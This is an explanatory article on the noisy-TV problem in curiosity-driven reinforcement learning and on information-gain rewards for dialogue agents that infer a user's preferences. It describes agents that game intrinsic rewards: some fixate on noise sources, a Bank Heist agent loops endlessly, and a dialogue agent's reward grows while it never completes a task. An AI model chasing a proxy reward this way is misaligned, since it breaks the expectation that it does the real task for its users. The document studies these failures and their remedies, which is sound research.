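# The noisy-TV problem and information-gain rewards in reinforcement learning for dialogue agents

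## Rewards, beliefs and a user whose preferences are hidden

The noisy-TV problem is a failure of artificial curiosity in which an agent rewarded for encountering the unexpected can keep watching a source of pure noise, such as television static, and learn nothing from it. A related difficulty arises with dialogue agents, which are conversational programs built on large language models. Some researchers train these agents with an added reward for learning about the person they talk to, so that a tutor finds out how a pupil likes to study or an adviser what a client enjoys. Whether the agent learns anything true about that person depends on how the reward measures learning.

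Reinforcement learning trains a program by trial and error. The program acts, receives a number called the reward, and adjusts itself to collect more reward in future.

### A conversation as a learning problem

When a teacher agent explains photosynthesis to a student, the state is the transcript so far, and the action is the teacher's next utterance, a whole message rather than a single word. After the student replies, the transcript with both new messages added becomes the next state. The policy is the rule that turns a transcript into an utterance. Here the policy is the language model itself, and training changes its weights. *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback* (Shani, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) models dialogue this way. *Enhancing Personalized Multi-Turn Dialogue with Curiosity Reward* (Wan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) builds on that work in CURIO, a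 method for training dialogue agents to learn about their users.

Every turn can bring a reward, and training aims at the highest expected total, in which later rewards count for less:

$$r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1. Wan and colleagues set it to 0.95 and limited each lesson to ten turns, so a reward of 1 in the tenth turn is discounted to $0.95^9$, or about 0.63, when valued from the first turn.

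The reward for a lesson usually comes from another model. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, and a reward model learns to predict their choices. For their teaching task, Shani and colleagues replaced the people with a large language model, Gemini Ultra, which picked the better of two complete lessons.

### Why a reward at the end teaches so little

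Shani and colleagues used complete lessons because a rater who sees only one turn cannot tell whether the chatbot was right to ask a question. A chatbot should usually answer directly, but if it lacks some fact about the user, asking for it may be better. The value of asking depends on the reply and on what the chatbot does with it. To test this, they trained some teacher models on ratings of single turns and others on comparisons of whole conversations. With a 3-billion-parameter policy, the judge's average preference for the whole-conversation version of RLHF was 0.82, where 0.5 would be a tie. With a 770-million-parameter policy it was 0.55, an advantage in the same direction but much smaller.

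The end of the conversation is therefore the natural place for the reward, but a reward given only there is hard to learn from. Suppose the teacher asks in its first turn how the student likes to learn, drifts off the subject in the fourth, tells a good story in the sixth, and receives a 1 at the end. The 1 doesn't single out the opening question. The simplest training methods adjust the probability of every utterance in the lesson in the same direction, including the digression. This is called the credit assignment problem, and a reward that arrives so rarely is called a sparse reward. Zhang (2026), in *From Reasoning to Agentic*, a survey of 69 papers on the subject, notes that conversations and tool-using tasks can run from ten to more than a hundred turns, and that one wrong step at turn 3 then receives the same penalty as dozens of correct steps after it. *EIBench* (2026) and *MICA*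 (2026), which both train agents for emotionally difficult conversations, are motivated by the same problem.

The usual way to carry the final reward back to earlier turns is to use a value model, which predicts from a half-finished transcript how much reward is still to come. An utterance that raises the prediction gets credit immediately. Wan and colleagues also use such a model. However, a value model must learn from the same sparse rewards, and *MICA* warns that its errors can accumulate over long conversations.

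Early in training, an agent may succeed so rarely that there is almost no reward to carry back to earlier turns. Wan and colleagues illustrate this with a simplified conversation in which the agent picks a fixed number of questions from a catalogue. In one version, it earns a reward only if it asks all the useful ones. If five of 20 questions are useful and the agent asks five per conversation, only one of the 15,504 possible sets earns the reward, so an agent that chooses at random will rarely succeed. If the agent also receives a signal after each question showing whether it was useful, it can sort the whole catalogue in four conversations by asking five new questions in each.

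That signal is an intrinsic reward: an added reward for exploring or learning, whatever the result of the task. The reward for the task itself, here a good lesson, is the extrinsic reward. The policy trains on a weighted sum of the two,

$$r_t = \alpha_{\text{ext}} R^{\text{ext}}_t + \alpha_{\text{int}} R^{\text{int}}_t,$$

in which the extrinsic part is zero at every turn except the last and the intrinsic part can differ from zero at any turn. (Wan and colleagues also subtract a penalty when the policy drifts far from the model it started as.) *Intrinsic Credit Assignment for Long Horizon Interaction* (2026) uses a sum of the same kind, with a bonus at each turn for any growth in the agent's belief in the correct answer.

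Intrinsic reward may also help when training data represent some kinds of user more than others, as they usually do. If most students in the data like stories, a policy that tells everyone stories already scores well. Wan and colleagues argue that training then gives the policy little incentive to try anything that would serve the other students. A reward for finding out what kind of student it is talking to provides that incentive.

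The catalogue example is a favourable case because its signal is always right. Rewarding every turn does not in itself improve performance. *Coverage, Not Targeting* (2026), a study of tool-using agents, cites earlier evidence that naive per-turn rewards can make performance worse. Its own experiments redistributed the final reward without adding information, and spreading the credit evenly over the turns worked better than concentrating it on turns chosen by a rule of thumb. An intrinsic reward does add information, because it measures what the agent has found out about its user, so the quality of that measurement matters a great deal.

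### The student's preference as a hidden state

The teaching task comes from Education Dialogue, a dataset by Shani and colleagues. Their instructions for generating it give the student a preferred way of learning that the teacher does not know beforehand. In one sample lesson on the periodic table, the student asks for a class discussion, the teacher insists on lecturing, and after several more requests the student gives up and ends the conversation. In another, the teacher also prefers to lecture but agrees to try a discussion, and the student follows the material.

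Wan and colleagues keep two of the dataset's learning styles, which serve as a running example here. A teacher agent faces a student who prefers either stories or hands-on work. During training, a language model called the user simulator plays the student. Its instructions include the student's preference, while the teacher's include only the topic. The student's preference is the user type, $u$, and its true value is $u^*$.

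When the agent can see everything that matters for the next step, the model is a Markov decision process. When part of the state is hidden, it is a *partially observable* Markov decision process, or POMDP. In the lesson's POMDP, the full state is the pair $(s_t, u)$, where $s_t$ is the transcript, which the teacher sees, and $u$ is the user type, which the teacher does not see. The user type influences both what the student says next and how good a given utterance is, since a story that delights one student can bore another.

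Dialogue researchers were using this model long before language models could hold a conversation. According to the survey *Conversational Agents* (2022), the field moved away from fully observable models because a system can never know the user's goal, or even the user's last message, with certainty. *Planning and Acting under Uncertainty* (2013) made the user's intention part of the hidden state of a spoken-dialogue system. In *Model-based Bayesian Reinforcement Learning for Dialogue Management* (2013), the system receives a speech recogniser's ranked list of guesses, so both the user's words and the intention behind them are uncertain. In a typed conversation, the system receives the user's exact words but still can't observe the intention behind them.

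Wan and colleagues assume that the user type stays the same throughout the conversation. That seems harmless for a ten-turn lesson, but people change over longer periods. *HorizonBench* (2026) addresses this case with a test of personalization across many conversations. It also points out that the same history can fit several accounts of what the user wanted and when.

### From Bayes' rule to a user model

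The teacher cannot see $u$, so it can only have a belief $b_t$, which is a probability distribution over user types after $t$ turns. In the running example, the belief is one probability for each of the two user types, and it starts at 50/50.

Bayes' rule gives the correct way to revise it. After each exchange, multiply the old probability of each type by the chance that a student of that type would have replied as this one did, then rescale so that the results add up to 1:

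$$b_{t+1}(u) \propto P(\text{reply} \mid s_t, a_t, u)\, b_t(u).$$

A good question is one that students with different preferences tend to answer differently. Suppose the teacher asks how the student would like to approach photosynthesis, and the student asks for a story. Suppose also that 45% of students who prefer stories would reply this way, and 5% of those who prefer hands-on work. Multiplying by the prior probabilities gives 0.5 × 0.45 = 0.225 and 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.025, which rescale to 0.9 and 0.1. The belief has moved from 50/50 to 90/10 in favour of stories. If the teacher had only announced the topic and the student had said "OK", the belief would not have changed, because both types are equally likely to give that reply.

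A more certain belief about the student helps the teacher teach. If a story-based lesson earns a reward of 1 with a student who likes stories and 0 with the other kind, the teacher should expect 0.5 from it at the start and 0.9 after the student's reply. The argument for rewarding an agent for learning about the user is that what it learns early should increase its extrinsic reward later.

Bayes' rule needs the probability of every possible reply from every type of user, which nobody has for free conversation in English. Language-model systems therefore usually replace the update with a user model, a component that reads the conversation and outputs the belief directly. In the teaching task of Wan and colleagues, the user model is Gemma 7B, a language model with about 7 billion parameters. Its prompt contains two worked examples, the transcript so far (the teacher's lines as well as the student's)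 and a multiple-choice question asking whether the student probably likes hands-on activities or storytelling. Converting the model's scores for the two answers into probabilities gives the belief. Some systems stay closer to Bayes' rule. *Know You Before You Speak* (2026) first predicts the user's present state from its previous belief and its own last action, then corrects the prediction based on what the user says.

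A 90% from a user model may not mean the same thing as a 90% from Bayes' rule. If the assumed reply rates are right, Bayes' rule gives calibrated beliefs, so nine in ten of the students it gives a 90% chance of liking stories do like them. A language model's probabilities are not guaranteed to be calibrated, and they depend partly on engineering choices. Wan and colleagues convert scores to probabilities with a setting called temperature, which they fix at 5. Under the standard formula, scores that would give 90/10 at a temperature of 1 give about 61/39 at a temperature of 5.

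### Uncertainty and change in bits

To turn a belief into a reward, the trainer has to reduce it to a single number, usually one of two quantities from information theory.

Entropy measures how spread out a belief is:

$$H(b) = -\sum_u b(u) \log_2 b(u).$$

Entropy is measured in bits when the logarithms are base 2. A 50/50 belief has an entropy of 1 bit, the same as a fair coin toss, and complete certainty has an entropy of 0. The 90/10 belief has an entropy of 0.9 × 0.152 + 0.1 × 3.322 = 0.469 bits, so the student's request for a story lowered the entropy by 0.531 bits.

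The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how far a new belief has moved from an old one:

$$D_{\text{KL}}(b_{t+1} \,\|\, b_t) = \sum_u b_{t+1}(u) \log_2 \frac{b_{t+1}(u)}{b_t(u)}.$$

For each user type, the logarithm counts how many times the probability has doubled, or halved if the count is negative. These counts are then averaged, weighted by the new probabilities. The probability for stories rose from 0.5 to 0.9, which is 0.848 doublings, while the probability for hands-on work fell from 0.5 to 0.1, which is −2.322 doublings. The weighted average is 0.9 × 0.848 − 0.1 × 2.322, again 0.531 bits.

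The two figures agree because the old belief was 50/50, and the divergence from an even belief always equals the fall in entropy. From any other starting belief, the two can differ. If the student's next remark moves the belief from 90/10 back to 50/50, entropy rises by 0.531 bits, so a reward for falling entropy would be negative. The divergence, which is never negative, is 0.737 bits, larger than before.

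An entropy reward is an intrinsic reward for a low-entropy belief or for a fall in entropy. An information-gain reward is an intrinsic reward equal to the divergence of the new belief from the old. Can a dialogue agent earn either reward while its belief about the user is wrong? If trainers base the reward on the user's true type instead, which faults does that fix, and what do they need to know beforehand?

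## The noisy-TV problem and its remedies

Researchers used information gain to fix an older kind of artificial curiosity, which rewards an agent for being surprised, before anyone used it to reward a dialogue agent. The agents in that earlier work move through mazes and video games, and they learn how their surroundings behave rather than what a person prefers.

### Surprise as a reward

A curious agent of this kind has a world model, a second network that predicts the next observation from the current one and the action the agent has just chosen. The intrinsic reward is the size of the model's mistake. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, write it as

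$$r_t = -\log p\big(\phi(x_{t+1}) \mid x_t, a_t\big).$$

Here $x_t$ is the observation, usually an image, $a_t$ is the action, and $\phi$ is a network that condenses the image into a shorter list of numbers, its features. This reward is called surprisal. With base-2 logarithms, it is 1 bit for an outcome to which the model gave a probability of 1/2, and zero for an outcome to which it gave a probability of 1. In their experiments, Burda and colleagues used the squared distance between the predicted and actual features. This is the same reward, up to constants, if the model's errors follow a bell curve of fixed width.

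The world model trains on whatever the agent sees, so a corridor that the agent has walked fifty times becomes predictable and stops producing reward, and the agent gets more reward by going somewhere new. Burda and colleagues trained agents on this reward alone in 54 environments, 48 of them Atari games, and hid both the score and the signal that a game had ended. In 75% of the Atari games, one version still scored more points than an agent pressing buttons at random, and the Super Mario Bros. agent discovered 11 levels.

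Curiosity also helped when the extrinsic reward was sparse. In a three-dimensional maze of nine rooms, the agent started in the room furthest from the goal and earned a reward of 1 only for reaching the goal. Agents trained on that reward alone did not find the goal in any trial, while agents that also received a curiosity bonus typically learned to reach it every time.

### Why noise never stops paying

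This reward treats every surprise as something still to be learned, and some surprises are not. Let $\mu$ be the true average of the next observation $x$ in a given situation, and $\hat{x}$ the model's prediction. The expected squared error then has two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(x - \hat{x})^2\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[(x - \mu)^2\big] + (\mu - \hat{x})^2.$$

A model's prediction error has two parts. The first is noise, the scatter of outcomes around their average, which no prediction can reduce. The second is the gap between the model's prediction and the best possible one, which training can close. *Escaping Stochastic Traps with Aleatoric Mapping Agents* (Mavor-Parker, Young and colleagues, 2021) divides this gap into bias, which comes from the model's design, and variance, which comes from having seen too little data. A curious agent should go where the variance is large, because more data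 would reduce it, but the agent observes only the total error.

A lever that always opens a door and a fair coin show how quickly the two kinds of error diverge. Suppose a predictor estimates probabilities by counting, starting from one imaginary observation of each outcome. Its loss is 1 bit on the first pull of the lever, 0.585 bits on the second and 0.014 bits on the hundredth, and the first thousand pulls total just under 10 bits. The loss on the coin is 1 bit every toss, even for a predictor that knows the coin is fair, so a thousand tosses total 1,000 bits. An agent that receives these losses as its reward should toss the coin instead of pulling the lever.

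Statisticians distinguish epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (Hou, An and Du, 2025) defines epistemic uncertainty as the kind that comes from the model's limited knowledge and shrinks with more experience. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness in the environment or the sensors, and collecting more data does not remove it. The noisy-TV problem arises when a reward does not distinguish between the two.

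Whether something acts as noise depends partly on the learner. Burda and colleagues point out that a poor learning algorithm, too simple a model or a hidden part of the state can produce the same trap in a world with no randomness. For example, the starting value of a computer's random-number generator fully determines its output, but a network that cannot work out that value can predict the output no better than it could predict static.

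Rewarding the agent based on visit counts instead of prediction errors does not by itself solve the noisy-TV problem. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (2026) analyses a small environment where every observation carries one of four labels, and the agent can either make a useful inspection or keep a changing display running. The bonus for a label already seen $N$ times is $1/\sqrt{N+1}$. After an inspection, almost every observation carries the same label, while the display keeps producing several. Seeing one label 64 times gives a total bonus of 14.6, while 64 sightings spread evenly over four labels give 26.7. Over any horizon of 64 steps or more, every policy that maximises the bonus skips the inspection.

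### From 1991 to a television in a maze

In *A possibility for implementing curiosity and boredom in model-building neural controllers* (1991), Schmidhuber proposed rewarding a controller whenever its world model's predictions were wrong. As the model improved, the reward would fall, and the controller would become "bored" and move on. In *Curious Model-Building Control Systems* (1991), Schmidhuber observed that in a world with some randomness, the controller would instead settle on whatever is inherently unpredictable, because the model's continuing errors there would keep producing reward even though the model could not be expected to improve.

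By 2018 the television had become a common thought experiment. Burda and colleagues had seen no sign of the problem in their games, so they tested it directly by putting a television in the nine-room maze and giving the agent an extra action that changed the channel at random. They tested two kinds of features. The first came from a fixed network with random weights. The second, inverse-dynamics features, came from a network trained to predict which action led from one frame to the next. This training encourages the network to keep information about what the agent's actions affect and discard the rest, so its features should exclude a television that flickers by itself. They offer no protection when the agent can change the channel, because the new channel is then an effect of the agent's own action.

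Burda and colleagues report that the television "drastically slows down learning" with both kinds of features, but they give only learning curves, with no figure for the delay. Some agents eventually reached the goal consistently in long enough runs. This fits the argument in *Surprise-Based Intrinsic Motivation for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2017) that surprisal turns into pure noise-seeking only when the world model is nearly perfect, and by then the agent may already have found the extrinsic reward. The argument is much weaker if noise dominates the reward from the start, as it can when a screen produces larger errors than anything else in the maze.

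The noisy-TV problem can also occur without an artificial television. Mavor-Parker and colleagues found an example in the Atari game Bank Heist, in which a getaway car drives through mazes, robs banks and drops dynamite. Whenever the car leaves a maze and comes back, the banks reappear in random places. An agent with inverse-dynamics curiosity learned to go in and out endlessly while dropping dynamite, because it could predict neither the banks' locations nor the explosions. Its score rose because banks sometimes reappeared on top of the car, but it covered much less of the maze, so the score was a misleading measure of exploration.

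Newer tests still give the agent the equivalent of a TV remote control. In the noisy versions of the environments in *CIG* (2026), a method based on conditional information gain, the agent decides when part of the image refreshes but cannot influence what appears there.

### Paying for improvement

Schmidhuber's own remedy rewarded improvement in the world model instead of its error. A separate module estimated how reliable the model was in each situation, and the controller's reward was the change in that estimate. In a simulated world of 100 states, some with predictable reactions and some with random ones, the model's error on the predictable reactions fell up to ten times faster than with random exploration.

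In its simplest form, this learning-progress reward compares the error on one transition before and after the model trains on it:

$$r_t = e^{\text{before}}_t - e^{\text{after}}_t,$$

where $e_t$ is the prediction error on the transition at step $t$. When the model has learned all it can, the old and new versions agree and the reward vanishes, for the lever and the coin alike.

Progress is hard to measure from a single outcome. Suppose the counting predictor has seen five heads and five tails, and the next toss is heads. The update raises its probability of heads from 1/2 to 7/13, so its loss on that toss falls from 1 bit to 0.893. The agent receives a reward of 0.107 bits although it has learned nothing useful about the next toss. This false progress shrinks as the predictor's counts grow. A neural network trained at a fixed learning rate keeps adjusting to its latest example, so its false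 progress may not disappear.

Experiments in *World Discovery Models* (Azar, Piot and colleagues, 2019) support this. They tested several rewards in a world with a central room and four side rooms, where the agent sees only the cells around it. One side room held an object that stayed in place during an episode but began each episode somewhere new. Another held a white-noise object, which jumped to a random cell at every step. In a 400-step episode, an agent rewarded for prediction error saw the white-noise object for 158.3 steps on average and the fixed object for 0.1. An agent rewarded for learning progress, measured against a slightly older copy of its network, saw them for 22.5 and 27.3 steps. An agent acting at random saw them for 24.6 and 14.1 steps, so rewarding learning progress removed the attraction to noise but created little attraction to the fixed object.

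### Information gain about the model's parameters

Instead of one world model whose error rises and falls, the agent can have a belief about which world model is correct. An observation is then informative to the extent that it changes the belief. Houthooft, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *VIME*, turned this into a reward for deep reinforcement learning:

$$r'_t = r_t + \eta\, D_{\text{KL}}\big[p(\theta \mid \xi_t, a_t, s_{t+1}) \,\|\, p(\theta \mid \xi_t)\big].$$

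Here $\xi_t$ is everything the agent has experienced so far, $\theta$ are the parameters of the world model, and $\eta$ sets the weight of the bonus. The bonus is the divergence of the new belief about $\theta$ from the old one. The information-gain reward described for a student is the same quantity, computed for a belief about the student.

The coin example shows why this should work. A learner that initially treats every bias from 0 to 1 as equally likely gains 0.279 bits of information about the coin's bias from the first toss. After 100 tosses that split evenly between heads and tails, the next toss adds only 0.007 bits, even though its outcome still has 1 bit of surprisal.

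For a neural network, however, Bayes' rule requires a sum over every possible setting of the weights, which nobody can compute. Houthooft and colleagues instead used a Bayesian neural network that describes each weight by a bell curve with a mean and a width, and treats the weights as independent. After each transition, the method estimates how one training step on that transition would change the curves, and the reward is the divergence between the curves before and after. A shift in a weight's mean adds more to the reward if there was already little uncertainty about that weight.

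Houthooft and colleagues tested the bonus on control tasks with very sparse rewards, including a car that has to escape from a valley and a simulated runner that gets no reward until it has moved five units forward. Agents that explored by adding random noise to their movements almost never reached the goals, and agents given a bonus for prediction error did not do well either. Agents using VIME reached the goal in most cases. These tasks had no equivalent of the noisy television, so the results show that the bonus encourages exploration but not that it ignores noise. A small demonstration, in which the researchers gave the network unfamiliar data just before its 10,000th training step, comes closer to showing that it does. The divergence spiked, then faded as the network learned to fit the new data.

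The approximation is the weak point because the reward measures changes in the bell curves, while the guarantee about noise applies to the exact belief. *Can In-Context Learning Support Intrinsic Curiosity?* (2026) still describes Bayesian inference over possible environments as generally intractable and difficult to approximate. Hou and colleagues add that such methods require a lot of computation and are hard to scale to images.

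### What one observation says about a later one

Azar and colleagues avoided a belief over parameters altogether. Their method, NDIGO (Neural Differential Information Gain Optimisation), asks how much the latest observation helps to predict a later one:

$$r = L(o_{t+H} \mid h_{t-1}) - L(o_{t+H} \mid h_t).$$

$L$ is the surprisal of the observation $H$ steps ahead. The first term uses a prediction made without the latest observation, $o_t$, and the second uses a prediction that includes it. Both predictions account for the agent's actions in between. On average, the reward equals the additional information that $o_t$ gives about $o_{t+H}$. Static on a screen now does not help to predict static later, so both losses are large but nearly equal, and the reward is close to zero.

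In a world with five rooms, an agent that looked four steps ahead had the fixed object in view for 300.4 of the 400 steps and the white-noise object for 1.4. The fixed object doesn't move, so seeing it once improves every later prediction about that room.

More structured noise distracted the agent when its planning horizon was short. Azar and colleagues replaced the white-noise object with one that drifted, moving one cell in a random direction at each step. Seeing this object gives the agent real information by narrowing its next position to a few cells, but that information soon goes out of date, so the agent can always collect more. With a horizon of one step, the agent watched the drifting object for 356.1 steps and never saw the fixed one. A horizon of two steps gave almost the same result. With a horizon of four, the agent saw the drifting object for 0.4 steps and the fixed one for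 290.5.

A longer horizon is not always better, though. In a maze of six rooms in a row, agents with horizons of one and two steps reached the last room in 67.8% and 81.5% of episodes, respectively, while those with horizons of five and ten steps never reached it. The designer therefore has to match the horizon to the environment, and a horizon that prevents distraction by one kind of noise can make exploration worse in another environment.

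### Subtracting the noise

If prediction error is the sum of noise and ignorance, another remedy is to estimate the noise and take it away. The aleatoric mapping agents of Mavor-Parker and colleagues have a world model with two outputs for every pixel, a predicted value $\hat{s}$ and a predicted variance $\hat{\sigma}^2$. The reward, averaged over all pixels, is

$$r_t = (s_{t+1} - \hat{s}_{t+1})^2 - \eta\, \hat{\sigma}^2_{t+1}.$$

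The network learns which pixels are noisy without labels, by minimising a loss with two terms. The first is the squared error divided by the predicted variance, and the second grows with the logarithm of that variance. Predicting a high variance shrinks the first term but raises the second, so it lowers the total loss only where errors are persistently large. With equal weights on the two terms, the loss is lowest when the predicted variance equals the average squared error.

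In small grid worlds with a button that scrambled about half of the agent's view, agents with this reward explored almost as well as they did without the button. Agents rewarded for the raw error visited far fewer states. The method also did better than rewarding the raw error in noisy versions of Super Mario Bros. and Space Invaders. In Bank Heist it kept the car exploring the maze, although the score was poor because the endless resetting had earned so many points.

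Mavor-Parker and colleagues say the subtraction is not guaranteed to remove exactly the noise. A network has to learn the variance estimate, and such estimates are unreliable in unfamiliar territory, where a curious agent needs them. A new room and a noisy screen both produce large errors at first. If the network attributes the new room's errors to noise, the agent loses its reason to explore the room. The designer also has to choose the weight $\eta$, which Mavor-Parker and colleagues set to 1 in the grid worlds and Bank Heist and to 2 in Super Mario Bros. and Space Invaders.

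### Learning what the error should be

Two recent methods give the comparison itself to a second network. Hou and colleagues call theirs learning progress monitoring. Their reward is

$$r_t = g(o_t, a_t) - \varepsilon_t,$$

where $\varepsilon_t$ is the logarithm of the current world model's squared error, and $g$ is a network that predicts what that figure would have been, on average, before the model's latest update. On a noisy screen the old and new models do equally badly, and the reward is close to zero. The averaging addresses the weakness of the one-step version, where a single lucky or unlucky outcome can hide the progress. Hou and colleagues prove that a comparison with a single earlier error can be negative even when the model has gained information.

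Hou and colleagues also prove a link between the reward and information gain. If the noise is Gaussian and independent across observations, the reward is never smaller than the information gain times a constant. Under a further condition, the reward is zero exactly when the gain is zero. They describe the reward as a "monotone indicator" of information gain, but the inequality only limits how large the gain can be for a given reward, so a large reward could still come with a small gain.

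In one test, Hou and colleagues had agents try to get a car out of a valley, with an extra action that froze the car and replaced the observation with random numbers. They divided the possible positions and speeds into 100 bins and counted how many the agent visited. When they added the noise, coverage with learning progress monitoring fell from 76.5% to 67.0%, a relative loss of 12.4%. With inverse-dynamics curiosity, it fell from 90.9% to 12.8%, a relative loss of 85.9%. The aleatoric mapping agent, which covered only 33.0% without noise, fell to 13.2%.

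In this test, four of the six rival methods covered more of the space than learning progress monitoring when there was no noise. Its lead under noise was also modest. An ensemble method, which rewards disagreement among several world models, reached 61.0%, and the difference was within the variation between the five runs. The same pattern appeared in a three-dimensional maze with 2,176 reachable states. A rival method that rewards distance from remembered states did best in the clean maze, visiting 1,276 states. Learning progress monitoring did best with a flickering wall (1,434) and with noise that the agent could trigger (1,340).

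Bhaskara and Wang (2026), in *Curiosity-Critic*, start from the world model's total improvement over everything the agent has visited. Computing that at every step would mean testing the model on the whole history again and again. But for any one transition, the successive improvements add up to a simple difference, the error when the agent visited it minus the error at the end of training. The reward can therefore be

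$$r_t = e^{\text{before}}_t - c(s_t, a_t),$$

where $c$ is a second network, the critic, that predicts the error that will remain when the model has finished learning. For a noisy transition this remainder is the noise floor. Whereas learning progress monitoring pays for progress the model has just made, this reward pays for progress still to come.

The two ideas from 1991 are rough versions of the same formula. Setting $c$ to zero gives the reward for raw prediction error, which would be right in a world without noise. Setting $c$ to the error after one training step gives one-step learning progress. The critic trains on those same one-step errors, but it averages over many of them and over similar situations. Its task is also easier than the world model's, because it predicts only the size of the error, not what the agent will see.

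Bhaskara and Wang tested the reward on a grid of 30 by 30 cells, each showing a pattern of 200 black or white pixels. In one half of the grid every cell always showed the same pattern. In the other half, each cell drew a new random pattern at every visit. The agent started on the noisy side of the border and took 35,000 steps. The measure of success was the world model's error on the learnable half, averaged over five runs:

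| Reward | Final error on the learnable half |
|---|---|
| Error minus the true noise floor | 1.736 |
| Error minus the critic's estimate (Curiosity-Critic) | 1.858 |
| Random network distillation, given the agent's position | 2.220 |
| None (random movement) | 2.348 |
| One-step learning progress | 2.939 |
| Visit counts | 5.588 |
| Random network distillation, given the pixels | 6.842 |
| Raw prediction error | 7.114 |

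(Random network distillation rewards the error of a network that learns to copy a fixed random one, an error that is large for unfamiliar inputs.)

Predicting mid-grey for every pixel would give an error of 7.07, so the agent rewarded for raw error had learned nothing about the learnable half. It had moved entirely into the noise within the first few thousand steps, long before its model could have become accurate. The agent rewarded for one-step learning progress avoided this but still did worse than one that moved at random.

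The critic came within 5% of the true noise floor on the noisy cells by step 400, and its agent spent 70.9% of the last 5,000 steps in the learnable half. An agent given the true noise floor, which is normally unknown, spent 95.3% of those steps there. Random movement does well on an open grid because a wandering agent soon crosses the border, so the ranking might differ in a maze. Bhaskara and Wang have tested their method only on this grid, so it is unclear whether the critic would learn as quickly from real images.

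### Why a well-specified learner gains nothing lasting from noise

These remedies all try to reward the agent for what it learns, and information gain expresses that aim most directly. But the information gained is always about something in particular. *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that even a bonus for rarely seen observations can count as information gain if the learner models only how often each observation occurs. Such a learner gains information from a changing display, but only about the display's statistics.

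*Sampling Is Not Curiosity* (Amayuelas, Piękos and colleagues, 2026), which Schmidhuber co-wrote, objects to "curiosity" bonuses that measure how unusual a language model's own output is. It argues that in the older work on curiosity, the agent had to get better at predicting how its environment would respond.

The case for information gain is that it limits the total reward an agent can earn once the subject it is learning about is fixed. Houthooft and colleagues define the agent's aim as the total reduction in the entropy of its belief about the world model. The reductions at successive steps add up to the starting entropy minus the final entropy. If the list of possible models is finite, the final entropy cannot be below zero, so the total cannot exceed the starting entropy. For example, a learner choosing among eight equally likely models starts with 3 bits of entropy, so it can expect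 to earn at most 3 bits in total, however long it watches a television.

The divergence reward has the same expected total only under certain conditions. *Adapting Behaviour via Intrinsic Reward* (2019) proves that the expected divergence equals the information gain for a learner that updates its belief exactly by Bayes' rule, and stresses that the gain is relative to the models the learner considers. Outcomes must also occur as often as the learner's belief predicts. A learner is well-specified if the models it considers include the true one.

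Otherwise, the total reward can grow without limit. Suppose a learner watches a fair coin but considers only two possibilities, that it lands heads 90% of the time or that it lands tails 90% of the time. The learner starts at 50/50. One head moves its belief to 90/10, for a reward of 0.531 bits, and a tail then moves it back to 50/50, for another 0.737 bits. The learner should have expected at most 1 bit in total, but it has received 1.268 bits from two tosses that left its belief unchanged. A fair coin keeps bringing the belief back to 50/50, so the rewards keep adding up.

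If "fair" were among the learner's hypotheses, its belief would settle on that hypothesis and its information-gain reward would shrink toward zero. Information gain was proposed as a remedy for the noisy-TV problem on the understanding that a well-specified learner eventually stops gaining information from noise.

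## Information gain as a reward for asking questions

A curious agent can eventually learn a maze that stays the same between episodes, but a dialogue agent has to gather information about the user in every new conversation, even if it knows how its users behave in general. Researchers have proposed several rewards for gathering information about the user. Most are called "information gain", but they variously measure a change in a belief, a fall in entropy, or a change in what the agent does next.

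### Curiosity about the next dialogue state

*Curiosity-Driven Reinforcement Learning for Dialogue Management*, a Cambridge master's thesis (Wesselmann, 2018), was an early attempt to apply the older kind of curiosity directly to dialogue. Wesselmann trained a system that helps people find a restaurant. After each exchange, a belief tracker outputs 268 numbers that describe what the user seems to want, such as the probability that the user prefers somewhere cheap. The policy uses these numbers to pick one of 16 actions, such as asking about the area or naming a restaurant.

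The curiosity reward is the error of a network that predicts the tracker's next output:

$$r_t = \frac{\eta}{2}\,\big\|\hat{\phi}(b_{t+1}) - \phi(b_{t+1})\big\|^2.$$

Here $b_{t+1}$ is the tracker's output, $\phi$ condenses it into features, $\hat{\phi}$ is the prediction, and $\eta$ sets the weight of the reward. The features are the inverse-dynamics kind that Burda and colleagues tested in the maze. The agent also received −1 for every turn and +20 for a successful dialogue.

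Users of a dialogue system are unpredictable. When the system asks about price, the user may say that they have changed their mind and want Thai food. Even a cooperative answer is partly unpredictable, because the system can learn that a question about food usually brings a type of food but not which type. Wesselmann argued that the tracker's output has none of the random details that can hold a curious agent's attention forever in an image, such as leaves blowing in the wind. But late in training, according to the thesis, curiosity rewards remain only for actions that prompt unpredictable reactions from the user, so the reward has the same weakness as prediction error in the noisy-TV problem.

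The effect depended on the weight $\eta$. In the easiest test setting, a weight of 100 roughly cancelled the one-point penalty for each turn. The agent's total reward kept growing during training, but the agent never completed a dialogue successfully. With a weight of 10, it learned to succeed and then got worse as its reward continued to rise. With a weight of 1, reward and success rose together.

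At that weight, curiosity helped in a harder setting with simulated recognition errors. The best version succeeded in 95.6% of dialogues, compared with 92.3% for an agent that explored by taking random actions. Each agent had 4,000 training dialogues, and the curious agent's total included 1,000 that its prediction network needed before it could learn anything useful. The gain depended on the number of features. The best version used 200, and one with 120 succeeded in only 89.5% of dialogues. Wesselmann tested the method only on simulated users.

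Curiosity did little harm at a low weight partly because the system had so few actions. The question that earned the most curiosity reward was about the area, which a restaurant system should ask about anyway. An agent that writes its own questions has many more ways to get an unpredictable reply.

### A change in belief about what the user wants

Three years later, *What Does the User Want?* (Geishauser, Hu and colleagues, 2021) used the same software toolkit but rewarded changes in the tracker's belief instead of errors in predicting it. Its system, FeudalGain, has one policy for seeking information, which asks the user for details or confirms them, and another for everything else, including providing information and ending the dialogue.

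Training both policies on the extrinsic reward can mislead the one that asks questions. It may ask exactly the right ones and still receive no credit because the other policy said goodbye too early. Geishauser and colleagues therefore gave it a reward of its own, the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the beliefs before and after the user's answer:

$$r_t = \tfrac{1}{2} D_{\text{KL}}(p \,\|\, m) + \tfrac{1}{2} D_{\text{KL}}(p' \,\|\, m), \qquad m = \tfrac{1}{2}(p + p').$$

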